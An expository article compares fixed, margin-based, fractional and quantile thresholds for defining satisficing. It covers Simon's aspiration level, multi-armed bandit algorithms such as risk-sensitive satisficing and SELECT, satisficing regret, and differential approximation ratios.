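# Absolute, relative and quantile thresholds in definitions of satisficing

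## What a satisficing threshold is

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to explain how people and firms decide when they cannot survey every alternative. It has since spread to economics, computer science, evolutionary biology and philosophy.

A precise definition of satisficing needs a threshold that separates the options that are good enough from the rest. The threshold can be a fixed level of value (absolute), a level some distance below the best the agent could achieve (relative), or a rank, so that only the top part of the options passes (quantile). All three can give the same result in a single choice, but their results can differ when the options, the value scale or the agent's abilities change.

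### Simon's aspiration level

Economists of Simon's day described a decision maker who knows the alternatives, ranks every outcome on one scale and computes which alternative ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs such computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a rule that an organism with limited knowledge could carry out. His main simplification was to replace the graded scale of pay-offs with two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. He put the boundary between them at what psychologists call the aspiration level. In *Satisficing* (2022), Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs trace that term to work by Dembo in 1931 and Lewin in 1935, and define it as the minimum level on some scale that an alternative must reach before the agent will choose it.

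Simon's example is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An obvious objection is that he would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, though both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives, rather than choose between them. He also replied that if extra money matters less and less to the seller, a two-valued scale may be a tolerable approximation to his real preferences.

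A satisficing threshold can greatly reduce computation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game of chess, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. In the two positions he tried, a player looking for a clearly winning line, a "good" move rather than the "best" one, would need to examine fewer than 100. He drew the same contrast in linear programming, between testing whether a plan meets a list of requirements and finding the optimal plan. If the requirements include a minimum pay-off, the planner can stop once a plan meets them all, without checking whether a better plan exists.

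The 1955 paper does all this without the word "satisfice", which appeared in its 1956 sequel. A passage from the sequel, quoted in Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017), describes an organism looking for a path that allows "satisfaction at some specified level of all of its needs". Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture defines satisficing in terms of search and an aspiration level. The decision maker looks through alternatives until one meets the aspiration level, then chooses it.

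In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he also worked out how a fully rational house seller would set an acceptance price. The right price for a given day equals the expected sale price if the house stays unsold that day and the seller sets his later prices optimally. Computing it takes nearly complete information about the distribution of future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, so his aspiration level depends on the available offers only through his experience of them. At the moment of choice, the level is just a number, and the seller can compare an offer with it without knowing anything about the best offer he might ever get.

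### The general form

Write V(a) for the value of option a, where an option is anything the agent could choose: an action, a plan or a policy. Where outcomes are uncertain, V(a) is the option's expected value unless the text says otherwise. Every definition compared here then has the same shape:

acceptable set = all options a with V(a) ≥ threshold

The definitions differ only in how they fix the threshold.

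Simon's own rule is a threshold rule in which V(a) is the pay-off of the option's worst possible outcome instead of its expected value. He asked for an alternative whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory, a condition that involves no probabilities. If an outcome is satisfactory when its pay-off is at least t, then all of an option's outcomes are satisfactory exactly when its worst outcome is.

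Not every division into satisfactory and unsatisfactory is a threshold, though. A threshold also requires that anything at least as valuable as an acceptable option be acceptable. In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, the philosopher Michael Byron illustrates Simon's rule with a bettor who can keep his $10, bet it on a horse at 4:1, or bet it on a long shot at 24:1. The bettor counts winning more than $100 as satisfactory, and also losing his $10, because he at least had a chance to win. He counts breaking even as unsatisfactory, along with the $50 that the 4:1 horse would pay. Simon's rule therefore selects the long shot, the only option whose outcomes are all satisfactory. No cutoff on a scale of money reproduces these ratings, since a loss is satisfactory while a $50 payout is not.

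Simon also allowed pay-offs to have several components, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, each with its own minimum. As Artinger and colleagues point out, the agent then never has to weigh one attribute against another. Separate minimums don't require an overall ranking of the options, but a threshold that refers to the best achievable value does, because without a ranking there may be no single best value. Comparing the definitions therefore requires a single scale for the value of the options.

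The threshold form is still in use. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, represent the aspiration level as the point where a utility function steps up from 0 to 1, and let the agent's actual utility stray from that step by at most a tolerance ε. Using the proof assistant Lean 4, they show that the function determines the location of the step uniquely if ε is below 1/2. With two candidate locations, the utility of anything between them would have to lie within ε of both 0 and 1, which is impossible for so small an ε. (Their ε measures blur in the utility function. It is unrelated to the margin below the best, for which the same letter is standard.)

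### One option set, four thresholds

In this example, ten options are available, worth 12, 20, 31, 40, 48, 55, 61, 70, 82 and 90. The best achievable value, V*, is the highest value of any available option, or the least upper bound of the values if there is no highest. Here V* = 90. The table shows four ways to set the threshold.

| Kind of threshold | General definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
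| Fixed level | a number t that does not depend on which options are available | 60 |
| Margin below the best | V* − ε | 90 − 30 = 60 |
| Fraction of the best | c × V*, with c between 0 and 1 | 2/3 × 90 = 60 |
| Top-quantile cutoff | the value that only a share q of the options exceeds | 60, which 40% of the options exceed |

All four leave the agent with the options worth 61, 70, 82 and 90. An option that passes the margin test is called ε-optimal, so these four options are the 30-optimal ones. The top-quantile cutoff needs a probability distribution over the options to measure shares. This is the base distribution, D, which here gives each option a weight of one tenth. A less common definition, the fraction of the range, sets the threshold a given share of the way from the worst achievable value to the best. For a threshold of 60, that share is 48/78, or about 62%.

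The round figure of 60 was picked for the example, but the agreement between the definitions was not contrived. A threshold divides the ranked list into options that pass and options that fail, and ten options with different values can be divided in only ten ways if at least one must pass. A range of parameter values therefore gives the same division. These four options pass under any fixed level above 55 and up to 61, any margin from 29 up to but not including 35, or any fraction of the best between about 0.612 and 0.677.

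When the values in an option set are known, a fixed level t can be translated into a relative or quantile threshold. The equivalent margin is ε = V* − t, and the equivalent fraction is c = t/V*, provided V* is positive and t is not negative. The equivalent top share q is the share of the base distribution that falls on options worth at least t. Conversely, the agent can compute t from a margin, a fraction or a top share. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019) use this equivalence in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* to study a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") and learns their average rewards by trying them. For any set of average rewards and any threshold, they set ε to the largest average minus the threshold and get exactly the same good arms. They can therefore use one argument to study the minimum number of trials needed with either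 kind of threshold.

The one real exception is when t is above V*, as with a fixed level of 100 in the example, because then no option passes. A margin below the best can't produce this result, because the best option always passes. Simon knew that there might be no option that met his rule. He suggested that the aspiration level could fall until an option meets it, or that the agent could widen the search to alternatives it had left out.

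The definitions are interchangeable only within a single option set, because translating between them uses that set's V* or its whole ranking. A margin of 30 matches a level of 60 only when the best option is worth 90. Recomputing ε for each new problem so that V* − ε always equals 60 would amount to using a fixed level. The definitions therefore differ in which number stays constant from one problem to the next. If an option worth more than 90 is added, a fixed level stays the same, while a threshold defined by a margin or a fraction rises with the best value. If every value is multiplied by ten, a margin of 30 becomes far stricter. If some options are listed twice, the top 40% may no longer contain the same options.

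The definitions also differ within a single problem when the agent does not know the values. Suppose it has examined only two of the ten options and found them worth 40 and 61. It can tell that the second reaches 60, but not whether it is within 30 of the best or in the top 40%, because both depend on the eight options it has not seen. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson note that in the bandit problem, an algorithm does not know the largest average in advance, so it has to try every arm at least once to verify that the arm it recommends is within ε of the best.

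### Quantiles of options and quantiles of outcomes

The word "quantile" also appears in a theory of choice unrelated to satisficing. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek 2010) describes a decision maker who fixes a number τ between 0 and 1 and scores each uncertain act by the τ-th quantile of its distribution of utilities. For τ above 0, that is the smallest utility z such that the act has at least probability τ of yielding z or less. The decision maker picks the act with the highest score. With τ = 0.5, this means maximizing median utility instead of mean utility. The extreme values of τ give two older rules: τ = 0 gives maxmin, which picks the act with the best worst case, and τ = 1 gives maxmax, which picks the act with the best best case.

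The two uses can judge the same option very differently. Suppose the option worth 48 is a gamble that pays 80 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, while the other nine options pay their values for certain. Five of the ten options have a higher expected value, so the gamble is outside the top 40%. A median maximizer scores the gamble at 80, behind only the options worth 90 and 82. If the agent maximizes the τ = 0.25 quantile instead, the gamble scores 0 and comes last.

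A top-quantile cutoff accepts or rejects an option according to how many other options do better. Rostek's quantile is taken over the possible outcomes of a single option, and her decision maker chooses the option that scores highest, with no notion of good enough. An agent could combine the two by judging each option by its median and then accepting the top 40%. In this example, the gamble would then replace the option worth 61 among the accepted options. The two ideas are probably confused because both depend on the order of values and ignore the distances between them.

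### Acceptable options and the chosen option

A threshold sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable. It guarantees a minimum value but does not determine which acceptable option the agent takes. With the threshold at 60, an agent that works through the ten options from the bottom of the list and stops at the first acceptable one gets 61. An agent that picks at random from the four acceptable options, with equal chances, gets 75.75 on average. An agent could also compare all four and take the one worth 90, which is the same option a maximizer would choose.

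Simon usually used order of search to determine which satisfactory alternative the agent chooses: the agent takes the first one it evaluates. This rule makes a definite prediction for the house seller, because offers arrive in sequence, but it predicts little for the chess player, as Simon admitted, because he had no theory of the order in which players examine moves. The seller is also not indifferent among offers above the acceptance price. In the appendix, if several such offers arrive on the same day, the seller takes the highest.

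Byron distinguishes two uses of a satisficing rule. An agent can use it to decide when to stop looking, as when someone shopping for a dinner wine buys the first suitable bottle. It can also be used to judge which choices are rational when the alternatives are already available. Philosophers disagree about how much the rule permits in this second use. Michael Slote, who defends satisficing as a view of rationality, holds that an agent may knowingly choose the worse of two acceptable options. In Byron's example, someone who has a Zinfandel and a Shiraz and prefers the Zinfandel may still rationally open the Shiraz if it is satisfactory.

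According to Artinger and colleagues, Simon later thought "best so far" a better summary of satisficing than "good enough". If a searcher's aspiration level stays constant, the first option that is good enough is also the best so far, because every earlier one fell short. This may not be true if the level drops. A seller who refuses 55 while holding out for 60, then lowers his level to 50 and accepts 52, has accepted an offer that is good enough but not the best he has seen.

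## Fixed outcome levels

An agent that stops at the first good-enough option has to recognise one. With a fixed level t, it only has to check whether the option's own value is at least t. A threshold tied to the best value or to a rank can take much more work to check.

A fixed level usually comes from a need or requirement outside the choice. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) gives the example of an animal that must find food about once every two days to survive. It needs a feeding ground where at least half of its searches succeed, however good the best ground is. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) mentions cloud services that must complete at least 99% of requests within a time limit, and retailers who aim for a 90–95% chance that no product runs out. Some moral philosophers also treat "good enough" as a fixed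 level, for reasons unrelated to the effort or expense of searching.

Testing whether an option meets a fixed level is harder when one trial does not reveal the option's value. In a bandit problem, each pull gives only a noisy sample of an arm's average reward. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) therefore separates satisfaction (the arm's average reaches the level) from sufficiency (the agent is confident enough that it does). If an arm's average is a distance δ below the level, the agent may need on the order of 1/δ² pulls of that arm to rule it out. That is about 100 pulls for an arm 0.1 below the level and 10,000 for an arm 0.01 below it.

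### None, some or all

The ten options in the earlier example are worth between 12 and 90. None reaches a level of 100, four reach 60, and all ten reach 10.

If every option meets the threshold t, the threshold rules none of them out. An agent with a threshold of 10 may then get 12 when it could have had 90, and still meet its own standard. If only some options meet the threshold, the agent gets at least t, but the definition doesn't specify which of those options it chooses.

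Bandit researchers call a level realizable if at least one arm's true average reaches it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) points out that an agent that knows only sample averages can be wrong about whether a level is realizable. By chance, an arm can look satisfactory when none is, or the only arm that reaches the level can appear to fall short.

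### Fallbacks when no option passes

If t is above V*, the definition alone does not tell the agent what to do. The agent could keep searching, which makes sense if there may be options it has not yet found. But if the ten options are the only ones, an agent with a level of 100 that keeps choosing among them at random averages 50.9 per choice. With a level of 85, it would have found the option worth 90 and stayed with it, so the higher level makes it worse off.

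If the agent lowers the level instead, as Simon suggested, the result depends on the size of the steps. An agent that drops from 100 to 85 accepts only the option worth 90, while one that drops to 75 may take the option worth 82 instead. With very small steps, the agent always reaches the best option first.

If no option reaches the threshold t, the agent could also take the best one available. Its effective threshold is then the smaller of t and V*, so it satisfices when t is attainable and maximizes otherwise. With known values, this fallback needs no further search, because the agent must examine all ten options anyway to learn that none reaches 100. In a bandit problem, it needs more trials, because the agent must still learn which of several inadequate arms is best.

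Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, wrote algorithms that use two of these fallbacks. Simple-Sat pulls the arm with the highest average so far if that average reaches the level. Otherwise it picks an arm at random, and so keeps searching for a satisfactory one.

Their second algorithm, Sat-UCB, can fall back on looking for the best arm. When no arm's average so far reaches the level, it computes an optimistic estimate for each arm by adding an allowance for uncertainty to the average. The allowance is larger for arms with few pulls. If any of these estimates reach the level, Sat-UCB picks at random among those arms. If none do, it has evidence against every arm, and it pulls the one with the highest estimate, much as the standard algorithm UCB1 does when it looks for the best arm.

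### A level that only the best option meets

In the ten-option example, any level above 82 but no higher than 90 leaves only the best option acceptable. An agent that satisfices with a level of 86 is optimizing, even though its rule is not defined in terms of the best option.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi studied this case in bandit problems whose arms pay either 1 or 0. They place the level midway between the highest reward probability, p₁, and the second-highest, p₂, and call it an optimal aspiration level:

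t = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

Their agent uses a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing (RS). It gives each arm i a score and always pulls the arm with the highest score:

RS(i) = n(i) × (E(i) − t)

Here n(i) is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm, and E(i) is the arm's average reward so far.

Suppose two arms both have an average of 0.5, one after ten pulls and the other after two. If the level is 0.7, both averages are unsatisfactory and the scores are −2 and −0.4, so the agent explores by pulling the less familiar arm. If the level is 0.3, both averages are satisfactory and the scores are 2 and 0.4, so the agent plays safe and stays with the arm it knows better.

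Each reward raises an arm's score by 1 − t, and each failure lowers it by t, so the score of an arm with reward probability p changes by p − t per pull on average. If p is below t, the score falls on average until another arm's score is higher and the agent switches. If p is above t, the score tends to rise, so the agent stays with the arm. By contrast, an agent that always pulls the arm with the highest average may settle permanently on the second-best arm if a few early failures bring the best arm's average below p₂.

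Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if some arm is above the level, the RS agent eventually pulls only satisfactory arms. With the level at the midpoint, this means pulling only the best arm. They then consider regret, which is the total amount by which the average rewards of the chosen arms fall short of V*. Without prior knowledge of the rewards, regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of trials. With the midpoint level, they find that it stays below a finite limit. For two arms, their limit is

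(p₁ − p₂)/2 + 4σ²/(p₁ − p₂)

where σ² is the larger of the two reward variances. This comes to about 50 for reward probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and about 500 for 0.501 and 0.499. In 1,000 simulations of each case, average regret stayed under the limit. Even in the harder case, the agent was choosing the better arm in nearly every simulation after a million trials.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge in a footnote that their derivation is not fully rigorous. It treats the trials as independent and the number of pulls of each arm as fixed, though both depend on earlier rewards. The exact limit therefore rests partly on the simulations. The claim that regret can stay finite has firmer support, since Michel and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Bubeck and coauthors that regret can stay bounded if the agent knows a value separating the best arm from the rest.

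Any level between p₂ and p₁ works, so the agent does not have to know which arm is best or the exact midpoint. The level may also vary at first, if it later settles in that interval. But the interval can be very narrow. If 100 arms have reward probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest probability averages about 0.99 and the second-highest about 0.98. Several arms would typically exceed a level of 0.95, and often none would exceed 0.995.

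In simulations with 100 such arms, RS found the best arm faster than three other algorithms, but it received the correct midpoint each time. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi concede that this is a type of "cheating", but note that one of the other algorithms, εₙ-greedy, also requires the gap between the two best arms. UCB1-Tuned received no such information, so RS's advantage over it mostly shows how valuable the information is.

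Fixed levels have also been proposed as a way to find the best achievable value. Several agents attempt the same task in parallel, each with a higher level than the one before. If one agent succeeds and the next fails, the best achievable value lies between their levels, and further agents can narrow the interval.

### Satisficing regret

Ordinary regret is a poor measure of a satisficing agent's performance, because it counts a loss whenever the agent picks a good-enough arm that is not the best. Satisficing regret counts only shortfalls below the level:

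satisficing regret = sum over all trials of max(t − V(chosen arm), 0)

Suppose three arms have average rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the level is 0.6. An agent pulls the first arm twice, the second three times and the third five times.

| Arm's average reward | Pulls | Satisficing regret | Ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 |
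| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Each of the five pulls of the best arm exceeds the level by 0.2, but this surplus does not offset the earlier shortfalls. If the third arm's average were 0.95 instead of 0.8, ordinary regret would rise but satisficing regret would still be 0.9.

Even when a satisfactory arm exists, the satisficing regret of an algorithm such as UCB1 grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, because the algorithm keeps returning to arms below the level to check whether one of them is the best. Testing the arms for a while and then committing to one does not keep the regret constant either, because there is always some chance that the agent commits to an unsatisfactory arm and loses the same amount on every later trial.

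Michel and colleagues show that Simple-Sat avoids both problems when the best arm is strictly above the level. It stays with an arm while that arm's average is at or above the level and explores again if the average drops below it. In the three-arm example, their bound on its expected satisficing regret is about 47, regardless of the number of trials. Sat-UCB also has a constant bound in this case, and if no arm reaches the level, its ordinary regret grows only logarithmically, as with UCB1.

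Michel and colleagues also corrected an earlier claim that satisficing regret must grow logarithmically. The claim relied on a theorem about agents that must find every arm above the level, whereas a satisficing agent needs to find only one.

### How SELECT keeps satisficing regret constant

The bound for Simple-Sat becomes useless if some unsatisfactory arm is only just below the level. Ruling out an arm at a distance δ below the level takes about 1/δ² pulls, each with an expected shortfall of δ, so the total shortfall is about 1/δ. With a continuous range of options, such as the possible prices for a product, some unsatisfactory options may be arbitrarily close to the level. Feng and colleagues designed the SELECT algorithm for such problems. It repeatedly finds one promising arm and tests it, rather than ruling out every bad arm.

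SELECT works in rounds and uses an ordinary bandit algorithm designed to maximize reward. The numbers below are for an algorithm whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials.

1. In round i, SELECT runs the ordinary algorithm for 4^i trials and picks one of those trials at random. The arm pulled in that trial becomes the candidate. The ordinary algorithm pulls better arms more and more often, so candidates from later rounds tend to be closer to the best.
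2. SELECT pulls the candidate another 4^i times. Without these pulls, the next step would reject many good arms for lack of data.
3. It then computes a cautious estimate of the candidate's value: the average over its n pulls since the start of step 2, minus √(4 log n / n). SELECT keeps pulling the candidate while this estimate is at least t, and starts a new round when it falls below t.

In the three-arm example, the best arm exceeds the level by 0.2. In round 4, step 2 gives 256 pulls and the deduction is about 0.29, so even the best arm will probably fail. In round 5, it gives 1,024 pulls and the deduction falls to about 0.16, so the best arm will usually pass.

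The cautious estimate removes the difficulty with near misses. An unsatisfactory candidate fails after about one extra pull on average, however close it is to the level. Good candidates sometimes fail too, but less and less often. Feng and colleagues prove that once the rounds are long enough, each has at most a 1/4 chance of ending. The expected satisficing regret per round roughly doubles each time, while the chance of reaching the next round falls by at least a factor of four. The expected contributions of later rounds therefore shrink by about half each time, and their sum stays bounded however long the agent continues.

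This constant depends on how far the best option exceeds the level. With K arms it is roughly K/(V* − t), ignoring logarithmic factors, and Feng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. If V* equals t, the constant bound no longer holds, and SELECT guarantees only that satisficing regret grows more slowly than the number of trials. The constant bounds only the average regret over possible runs. Very bad runs can still occur too often, so Feng and colleagues designed a variant, SELECT-LITE, that makes them much rarer and still has constant expected satisficing regret.

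If the level is unattainable, no algorithm can keep satisficing regret constant. With a level of 0.9 and a best arm worth 0.8, the agent loses at least 0.1 on every trial. SELECT's ordinary regret is still guaranteed to grow no faster than that of the algorithm it uses to find candidates, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Candidates keep failing the test, so SELECT keeps returning to that algorithm for longer runs, and the candidates get closer to the best arm. SELECT therefore comes to favour the best available options without having to detect that the level is unattainable.

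These guarantees assume that the arms' average rewards never change. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) explains that if they change at known times, the agent can restart after each change, and its satisficing regret is then proportional to the number of stable periods. An agent that does not know when the changes happen cannot time its restarts this way.

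### Exploration under a level set too high

RS itself has no fallback for an unattainable level. Shinriki and colleagues tested how this affects performance in the second of two experiments. They simulated bandit problems with eight arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0, and drew the reward probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. They ran 1,000 simulations with the level at the midpoint between the two best arms and with the level at 1.0, which is attainable only if an arm gives a reward of 1 every time. Besides standard RS, they tested a version that adjusts its level from observations and a randomized version called Softsatisficing. They compared these with Sat-UCB+, a variant of Sat-UCB without a proven guarantee, and Thompson sampling, a standard optimizing algorithm.

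They measured ordinary regret so that they could compare satisficing and optimizing algorithms on one scale. When no option can reach the level t, ordinary regret ranks the algorithms exactly as satisficing regret would, because the two measures differ by t − V* per trial for every algorithm.

RS and Softsatisficing had lower regret than Sat-UCB+ when the level was at the midpoint. When the level was 1.0, their regret grew linearly and their two curves were almost identical.

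The RS score explains why exploration does not settle. Each pull changes an arm's score by p − t on average, which is negative for every arm if t is above all the reward probabilities. The score of whichever arm the agent pulls, even the best one, therefore falls until another arm's score is higher. Over time, each arm's share of the pulls becomes inversely proportional to the gap between t and its reward probability. Softsatisficing picks arms with probabilities in the same proportions, which is probably why the curves coincide.

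For eight arms with reward probabilities of 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 8/9, a level of 1.0 gives the best arm only 37% of the pulls under this balance. The agent then loses about 0.22 per trial compared with always pulling the best arm, while choosing at random would lose about 0.39. With a level of 0.9, just above the best arm's reward probability, that arm gets about 80% of the pulls and the loss falls to about 0.06. Regret is linear in both cases, but it grows much more slowly when the level is slightly too high than at the extreme level used in the experiment.

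The adjusted version of RS lowers the level as evidence accumulates. At each step, it finds the arm with the highest average so far and, for every other arm, computes a level above that average. The gap is large if the other arm has had few pulls, and shrinks towards zero as evidence grows that it is worse than the leading one. The agent uses the highest of these levels, or the original level if that is lower.

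Suppose the leading arm has an average of 0.8, the only other arm has an average of 0.6, and the original level is 1.0. If the other arm has had 5 pulls, the level stays at 1.0 and the agent still has reason to explore. The level falls to about 0.83 after 20 pulls of the other arm and to about 0.80 after 50. The leading arm's shortfall is then almost zero, so its score is too, and the agent stays with it.

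With an original level of 1.0, the adjusted version had lower regret than both standard RS and Sat-UCB+. It also did well when it started from the midpoint, so in these simulations being able to lower the level did little harm when the level was already right. The simulations covered only rewards of 0 or 1 with unchanging probabilities. The finite limit on regret doesn't apply to the adjusted version, because its level isn't guaranteed to lie between the average rewards of the two best arms.

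Adjustment also changes the kind of threshold the agent uses. The level now follows the best average the agent has observed, which is an estimate of V*, but it never rises above the original level.

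## Margins and fractions measured from the best option

Unlike the adjusted level in RS, a relative threshold rises as well as falls with V*. An agent can set one by subtracting an amount from V* or by taking a proportion of it.

### Additive and multiplicative definitions

Mason, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits*, study bandit problems in which the agent must find every arm that is nearly as good as the best one. They define "nearly as good" in two ways. With V(a) as the arm's average reward, the definitions are:

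- additive ε-good: V(a) ≥ V* − ε
- multiplicative ε-good: V(a) ≥ (1 − ε) × V*

Under the additive definition, an arm qualifies if its value is no more than ε below the best value, V*. Under the multiplicative definition, it qualifies if its value is at least a fraction c = 1 − ε of V*, so an arm "within 20% of the best" reaches 0.8 × V*. The symbol ε is therefore an amount of reward in the additive definition and a proportion in the multiplicative one.

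To convert one into the other, the agent needs V*:

margin = (1 − c) × V*

c = 1 − margin / V*

A threshold set at a fraction c of the best option's value, V*, requires V* to be positive. If c is 2/3, the permitted shortfall is 3 when V* is 9, 30 when it is 90, and 300 when it is 900. With a fixed margin of 30, an option must be worth about 97% of the best when V* is 900, but can be worth as little as 0 when V* is 30. A margin therefore suits an agent who settles to avoid a fixed burden, such as an hour of further comparison. A fraction makes more sense if the burden of doing better grows with the stakes.

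Mason and colleagues argue that a threshold relative to the best is often more natural than a fixed level, which they compare to an exam, or a fixed number of winners, which they compare to a contest. When a laboratory screens compounds for a new drug, no compound passes if the fixed level is too high, and the list fills up with weak compounds if the number of winners is too large. A rule that keeps everything within 20% of the most potent compound always keeps at least one, and never keeps one far worse than the best.

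Their other example is the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest, in which the public rates thousands of captions each week from 1 (unfunny) to 3 (funny). In one contest, 27 captions had average ratings within 20% of the best, while in another, 748 did. A fixed threshold of 1.5 would have admitted captions up to 30% below the best in the first contest, but only up to 15% below it in the second. A rating threshold or number of winners taken from past contests would therefore not have selected captions equally close to the best each week.

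However, because some compound always passes the relative rule, the least ineffective ones go on to further trials even if none of them works. A laboratory that wants to avoid both errors can require a compound to meet a minimum potency and also to come within 20% of the best.

A relative threshold also makes an option's status depend on the values of other options. *On the complexity of All ε-Best Arms Identification* (Al Marjani, Kocak and Garivier, 2022) describes how the set of additive ε-good arms can change. A good arm can become bad because its own average falls or because another arm's average rises. A bad arm can become good because its own average rises or because the highest averages fall, and several may have to fall. With a margin of 30 in the ten-option example, the option worth 48 passes only if no option is worth more than 78. Lowering the best option from 90 to 78 is not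 enough, because another option is worth 82.

A margin can also allow for errors in the estimated values, even if the agent would never knowingly accept less than the best. Suppose every estimate is off by at most 5. The best option may look up to 5 worse than it is, and a rival may look up to 5 better, so the best option's estimate is at most 10 below the highest. An agent that keeps every option within that margin will therefore keep the best one. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, give a similar reason for using margins in game theory, where an analyst can seldom be sure that a model's pay-offs are exactly right.

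### The choice of baseline

"Two thirds of the best" means two thirds of the way from zero to the best. An agent could start from somewhere other than zero. For a baseline b, the general rule is:

threshold = b + c × (V* − b)

If the baseline is the value of the agent's present state, this gives a fraction of the possible improvement, as in a moral rule that the philosopher Thomas Hurka has discussed. If the baseline is the worst achievable value, it gives the fraction of the range. The table shows the results for the ten-option example when c is 2/3 in each case and the agent's present state is worth 40.

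| Baseline | Threshold | Options that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (fraction of the best) | 60 | 61, 70, 82, 90 |
| Worst option, 12 (fraction of the range) | 64 | 70, 82, 90 |
| Present state, 40 (fraction of the improvement) | 73.3 | 82, 90 |

A higher baseline b gives a stricter threshold, because the threshold is a weighted average of V* and b. When c is 2/3, raising b by 3 raises the threshold by 1.

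A threshold set as a fraction of the possible improvement can be strict even when there is little to gain. An agent whose present state is worth 82 can gain at most 8, yet its threshold is 87.3 and only the best option passes. An agent that starts at 12 may take the option worth 70 and forgo 20. Whether that is sensible depends on why the agent is satisficing. If the aim is to avoid effort over small gains, the rule works against it by requiring the first agent to find the best option.

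The fraction of the range has a long history in research on approximation algorithms, which find good solutions to problems that are too hard to solve exactly. Researchers usually report the ratio between the value of an algorithm's solution and that of the best one. Hassin and Khuller point out in *z-Approximations* (2001) that this ratio may mean little if even the worst solution achieves it.

*Differential approximation* (Ausiello and Paschos, 2005) uses networks of nodes and links to show that even the worst solution can be within a fixed factor of the best. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link, and the task is to find the smallest. A simple algorithm always finds a cover at most twice as large as the smallest. But in many networks, every cover needs at least half the nodes, so taking all the nodes, which is the worst possible solution and requires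 no algorithm, also comes within a factor of two.

The nodes left out of a vertex cover have no links between them, so they form an independent set. Finding the smallest cover is therefore the same task as finding the largest independent set. Suppose a network has 100 nodes and its smallest cover has 50. A cover of 90 nodes is 1.8 times the minimum, but it leaves an independent set of 10 nodes when 50 were possible, or 20% of the best. The ratios differ because one counts the nodes taken and the other counts the nodes left out. Efficient algorithms can guarantee a cover at most twice the minimum size, but under standard assumptions in complexity theory, none can guarantee any constant fraction of the largest independent set in general.

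Ausiello and Paschos recommend the differential ratio, which gives a solution's position between the worst value and the best:

differential ratio = (worst − value) / (worst − best)

The differential ratio is (100 − 90) / (100 − 50) = 0.2 for the cover of 90 nodes and (0 − 10) / (0 − 50) = 0.2 for the independent set of 10 nodes. Accepting any solution with a differential ratio of at least c is the same as setting a threshold at a fraction c of the range.

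They also report a proof that no ratio computed from only the solution's value and the best value can stay the same when someone multiplies all values by a positive number or adds a constant to them. For example, multiplying by 89 and subtracting 7,920 turns 89 into 1 and leaves 90 as 90, so a measure unaffected by such changes would have to give 89 out of 90 and 1 out of 90 the same score. The same argument applies to any two values below the best, so the measure could not separate nearly optimal solutions from very poor ones. Fixing the scale requires a third value, such as the worst value.

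One drawback of using the worst value is that a terrible worst case makes mediocre solutions look good. In graph colouring, the task is to give linked nodes different colours using as few colours as possible, and the worst solution gives every node its own colour. Ausiello and Paschos cite an algorithm that guarantees a differential ratio of 289/360, or about 80%. In a network with 1,000 nodes that needs only 10 colours, a solution with 205 colours, more than twenty times the minimum, would meet that guarantee.

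The worst value can also be hard to find. For vertex cover, it is the total number of nodes. But for the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the worst solution is the longest round trip, which is as hard to find as the shortest. Some researchers have therefore used a reference value that is easy to compute and known to lie below every achievable value. A lower baseline gives a more lenient threshold, so a solution 80% of the way from such a reference value to the best value may be well short of 80% of the true range.

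### What each threshold assumes about the value scale

Many value scales are partly arbitrary. Temperatures can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and survey answers can run from 1 to 3 or from 0 to 2. If a threshold depends on an arbitrary feature of the scale, changing that feature can change which options the threshold accepts, even though the options are the same.

The table shows this for the ten-option example. Each entry is the number of options that pass. The thresholds keep their original parameters while all ten values are multiplied by 10, increased by 100, or squared, none of which changes the order of the options.

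| Threshold | Original values | Times 10 | Plus 100 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 60 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Margin of 30 below the best | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2/3 of the best | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 8/13 of the range (about 62%) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Top 40% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A fixed level works only if the whole scale stays fixed, since every change in the table moves the options relative to 60. A margin requires only that the unit stay fixed. Adding 100 to every value raises the best option and the threshold equally, but multiplying every value by 10 makes a shortfall of 30 equal to only 3 of the original points.

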